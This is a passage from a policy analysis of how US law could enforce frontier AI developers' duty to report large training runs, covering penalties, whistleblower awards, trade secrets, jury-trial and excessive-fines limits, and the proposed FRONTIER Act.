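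Congress could also pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Under the same rule, a $25 million penalty would yield an award of $2.5 million to $7.5 million, enough to make an engineer consider giving up a well-paid job. A larger penalty can therefore also improve detection, if whistleblowers receive a share of it.

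A registry would collect information about cloud customers who never train a large model, and it would be a valuable target for spies. Chaudhry expects chip verification to be fairly cheap because many chips already contain suitable features, but chip makers have been wary of government controls in hardware. In a 2025 post, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that kill switches and back doors would give hackers a way in. A feature that only reports a chip's location is less intrusive than one that can disable the chip.

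An agency also needs far more people than BIS's small survey staff to follow up on leads. A team of 40 at $250,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or about $670,000 for each of the 15 companies BIS expected to cover. The FRONTIER Act would charge larger developers fees, but only to pay for the registration system, so Congress would have to fund investigators separately or let the fees pay for them too.

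### Protecting trade secrets

Stronger confidentiality would give companies less reason to withhold reports. A new law could let the President release confidential submissions only in an emergency, and only after notifying the company.

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it explains the redaction, keeps the information for five years and sends the Under Secretary a full copy. Only officials with a specific need could see the confidential reports on incidents and internal risks. This would work for most information, but a full copy in a government database can still leak. The bill also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident and internal risk reports, which could add dozens of offices hackers might attack.

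For the most sensitive material, such as the defenses around a model's weights, the law could let inspectors read documents at the company without taking copies. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose similar conditions on their outside auditors, including limits on notes and a requirement to review documents on the premises. Without copies, officials would find it harder to compare companies or consult specialists elsewhere in government.

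Some companies may fear regulation more than leaks. Congress could bar the government from basing new rules or penalties solely on a company's report, as it did for cyber incidents. That would encourage candor, but it could prevent officials from acting on a danger the report revealed. A narrower protection would be safer. The government could not punish a company for a problem it reported promptly, but could still require the company to fix it.

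### Jury trials after *Jarkesy*

The cheapest way to impose a civil penalty is to let the agency decide the case itself, but the Seventh Amendment limits this by guaranteeing a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use in-house judges to fine people for securities fraud. As the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains, the Court stressed that civil penalties are meant to punish and that the SEC's claim closely resembled fraud cases that juries had heard for centuries.

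The "public rights" exception to the right to a jury trial covers some government claims that have no common-law counterpart. The Supreme Court applied it to workplace safety penalties in 1977, and in *Jarkesy* it compared those safety rules to a detailed building code. A duty to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations looks much more like a building code than like a rule against fraud.

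Appeals courts disagree about how far the exception goes. The Third Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration impose its own penalties under technical rules on shipping hazardous materials by air. The Fifth Circuit asks whether that kind of case has historically been left to agencies, and it stopped the health department from penalizing a seller of unauthorized vapes in-house. Courts might therefore uphold an in-house penalty for a missing AI report in Pennsylvania but not in Texas. The Supreme Court may clarify the exception this term in a case about the Labor Department's penalties against a New Jersey farm, according to *Former Attorneys General, Business Associations, and Former Department of Labor Leaders* (2026) from the Institute for Justice, which represents the farm.

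A drafter does not need to wait for that decision. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a procedure that gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a large role but leaves the final decision to a jury. The FCC had found that phone companies failed to protect customers' location data, and it assessed about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon.

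The procedure works in four steps:

1. The agency sends the company a notice describing the suspected violation.
2. The company replies in writing.
3. The agency decides whether the company is liable and announces a penalty.
4. If the company does not pay, the Justice Department can sue, and a jury can decide the facts from the beginning.

The Court held that the agency could lawfully issue its order without a jury because the order did not oblige anyone to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), Congress should copy two protections that apply before trial: the company faces no extra penalty or interest for not paying, and the agency cannot use the unpaid order against it in other matters.

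Gilbert Orbea, a lawyer at an organization that supported the FCC in the case, reads the decision in Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* as a sign that the Court will not extend *Jarkesy* to every kind of agency enforcement. The decision also makes it safer for companies to refuse to pay, and the Congressional Research Service expects that more of them may wait to see whether the Justice Department sues, which it may decline to do. Even with its large staff, the FCC did not issue its orders until 2024, six years after press reports of the phone companies' conduct, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 2026. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

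The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by having the Attorney General go straight to court. Congress could also let the new agency bring its own lawsuits, so that it would not have to rely on the Justice Department to prioritize a missing report. A jury trial need not make the size of the penalty unpredictable, because the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987) that a jury must decide whether a defendant broke the law but a judge can set the civil penalty.

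### Excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the leading Supreme Court case concerned a failure to report. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to fly out of the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. Taking the money abroad was legal, but failing to report it was a crime. The government tried to keep all of it, which the Court held would be grossly disproportionate because the money had no link to any other crime and the man had deprived the government only of information.

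An AI company could make the same argument, that it was free to train the model and its only offense was not informing the government. The argument would be strong against a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars for a late notice about a harmless model. It would be much weaker if the company had hidden evidence that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, since Congress could reasonably treat that information as far more important than a customs declaration.

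A drafter could reduce the risk by explaining in the statute why the government needs timely reports, which would help a court judge the seriousness of an omission. The statute could also set maximum penalties instead of minimums and require judges to consider the length of the delay, the company's reasons, its resources and the danger it concealed. It could reserve the largest penalties for deliberate concealment. It could also cap the total, because a daily penalty can grow very large if nobody discovers the violation for years.

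Courts have not settled how to judge whether daily penalties are excessive. In a 2019 case about a business that had gone years without compulsory insurance, Colorado's Supreme Court held that a court should look at each day's fine separately. On that approach, $250,000 a day for a company with a $500 million model would probably be acceptable, however long the delay lasted. Another court might look at the total. The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations, but a careful drafter would assume it does.

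### Compelled speech

A law that requires companies to report opinions can raise First Amendment problems even if the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. The court objected that the law made companies express a view on a controversial subject, even though the assessments were not for publication.

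The quarterly notice should therefore include operation counts, dates, locations and test scores. The law could require copies of whatever assessments a company had already made, rather than a new account of how dangerous its model is. A company might respond by making fewer assessments, so the law could name specific tests and require the raw results. Chaudhry recommends collecting raw data for a different reason: averages can hide the rare result that matters most.

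The FRONTIER Act is more exposed to this kind of challenge than a confidential notice requirement would be, because it requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and explain any major change. Congress could protect the simpler duties by stating that they remain in force if a court strikes down the rest.

### Objections to stronger penalties

Heavy penalties for failing to report can lead companies to send an agency many useless reports. The economist Előd Takáts analyzed this problem in bank reporting of suspected money laundering, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). Banks face fines for failing to report a suspicious payment but lose little by reporting an innocent one. If the fines are too high, banks report payments that are barely suspicious, and investigators cannot tell which reports matter. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee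 for each report.

The risk of over-reporting is small when companies must give notice that a run exceeds a fixed number of operations, because the rule needs little interpretation and perhaps 15 companies would file. The risk is greater for duties that require judgment. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen model behavior within a week of discovering it, and a developer facing a penalty of $1 million a day might report every oddity. The largest penalties should therefore apply to clear duties, with much lower ones for reasonable mistakes about what counts as unforeseen.

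Smaller developers have a different complaint, which is that the FRONTIER Act's basic duties and $1 million daily penalty apply to any developer above the computing threshold. The heavier duties apply only to companies that, over three years, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million. The bill also leaves some doubt about whether it covers a startup that fine-tunes another company's very large model, since the original run counts toward the model's total. Congress could specify that only a developer's own computation counts toward its duty to report. A penalty based on training cost would also burden small companies less than a fixed one.

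Large developers object mostly to intrusive requirements. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry pushed back on the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules. A duty only to report training runs would avoid the audits but give the government much less information about whether a model was safe.

The most serious objection is that an administration could use the penalties against companies it dislikes. Grabow argues that the DPA has let administrations of both parties subsidize favored industries, and officials with that discretion could also punish companies. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a reason to take this risk seriously. An agency that can ask vague questions and impose a $1 million daily penalty could find some fault with almost any developer's answers.

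Clear questions and a court's control over the size of the penalty would limit the abuse. So would the rule from the FCC case that an agency cannot use an unproven violation against a company in other matters. Congress could also require an annual public count of missed reports, investigations and penalties, which would make selective enforcement easier to see. None of this would stop officials from opening an investigation that made customers lose confidence in a company. A smaller maximum penalty would not fully solve the problem either, since the DPA's fines are tiny and officials turned to other measures.

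Some critics reject heavy federal duties altogether. In January 2025, the White House called the 2023 order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome and said they would stifle innovation. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a more technical criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the amount of computation is a poor and worsening guide to risk. If Hooker is right, a well-enforced duty could collect accurate reports about the wrong models. The best answer is that officials would use the notice only to decide where to look, and a company needs little time to send it. That justifies a short notice better than a large set of safety duties.

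The politics also favor a modest law. Londono (2026) supports light regulation that addresses core concerns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article, and points out that any bill could face a veto from an administration that wants to keep regulation light. The House has also been slow. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

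### Which additions are essential

A dedicated statute would need to add three things, and if any were missing, a company that wanted to hide a run could still do so at little risk. The first is an explicit duty to report, because every penalty depends on that duty and a company can otherwise spend months disputing whether it exists. The second is a civil penalty that runs from the original deadline and does not require proof of willfulness. Without it, a company could still wait for a court order and then comply without paying a penalty. The third is investigators and an independent source of information for the agency, because it cannot penalize a company for failing to report a run that nobody discovers.

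The next priority is long-term authority. A law that expired after three years could work well until then, but companies would have less reason to build reporting systems, and they would not have to file reports that fell due during a lapse.

The other additions are refinements. Tying the penalty to training cost would make it fairer and keep it from shrinking relative to that cost, but a fixed daily penalty would already deter most companies. Requiring an officer's certificate would make internal confusion a weaker excuse, and making concealment a felony would punish deliberate silence as seriously as lying. Better protection for trade secrets is the most valuable refinement because it would reduce what an honest company risks by reporting. It would do little to persuade a company hiding a dangerous test result, because that company wants to keep the result from the government itself.
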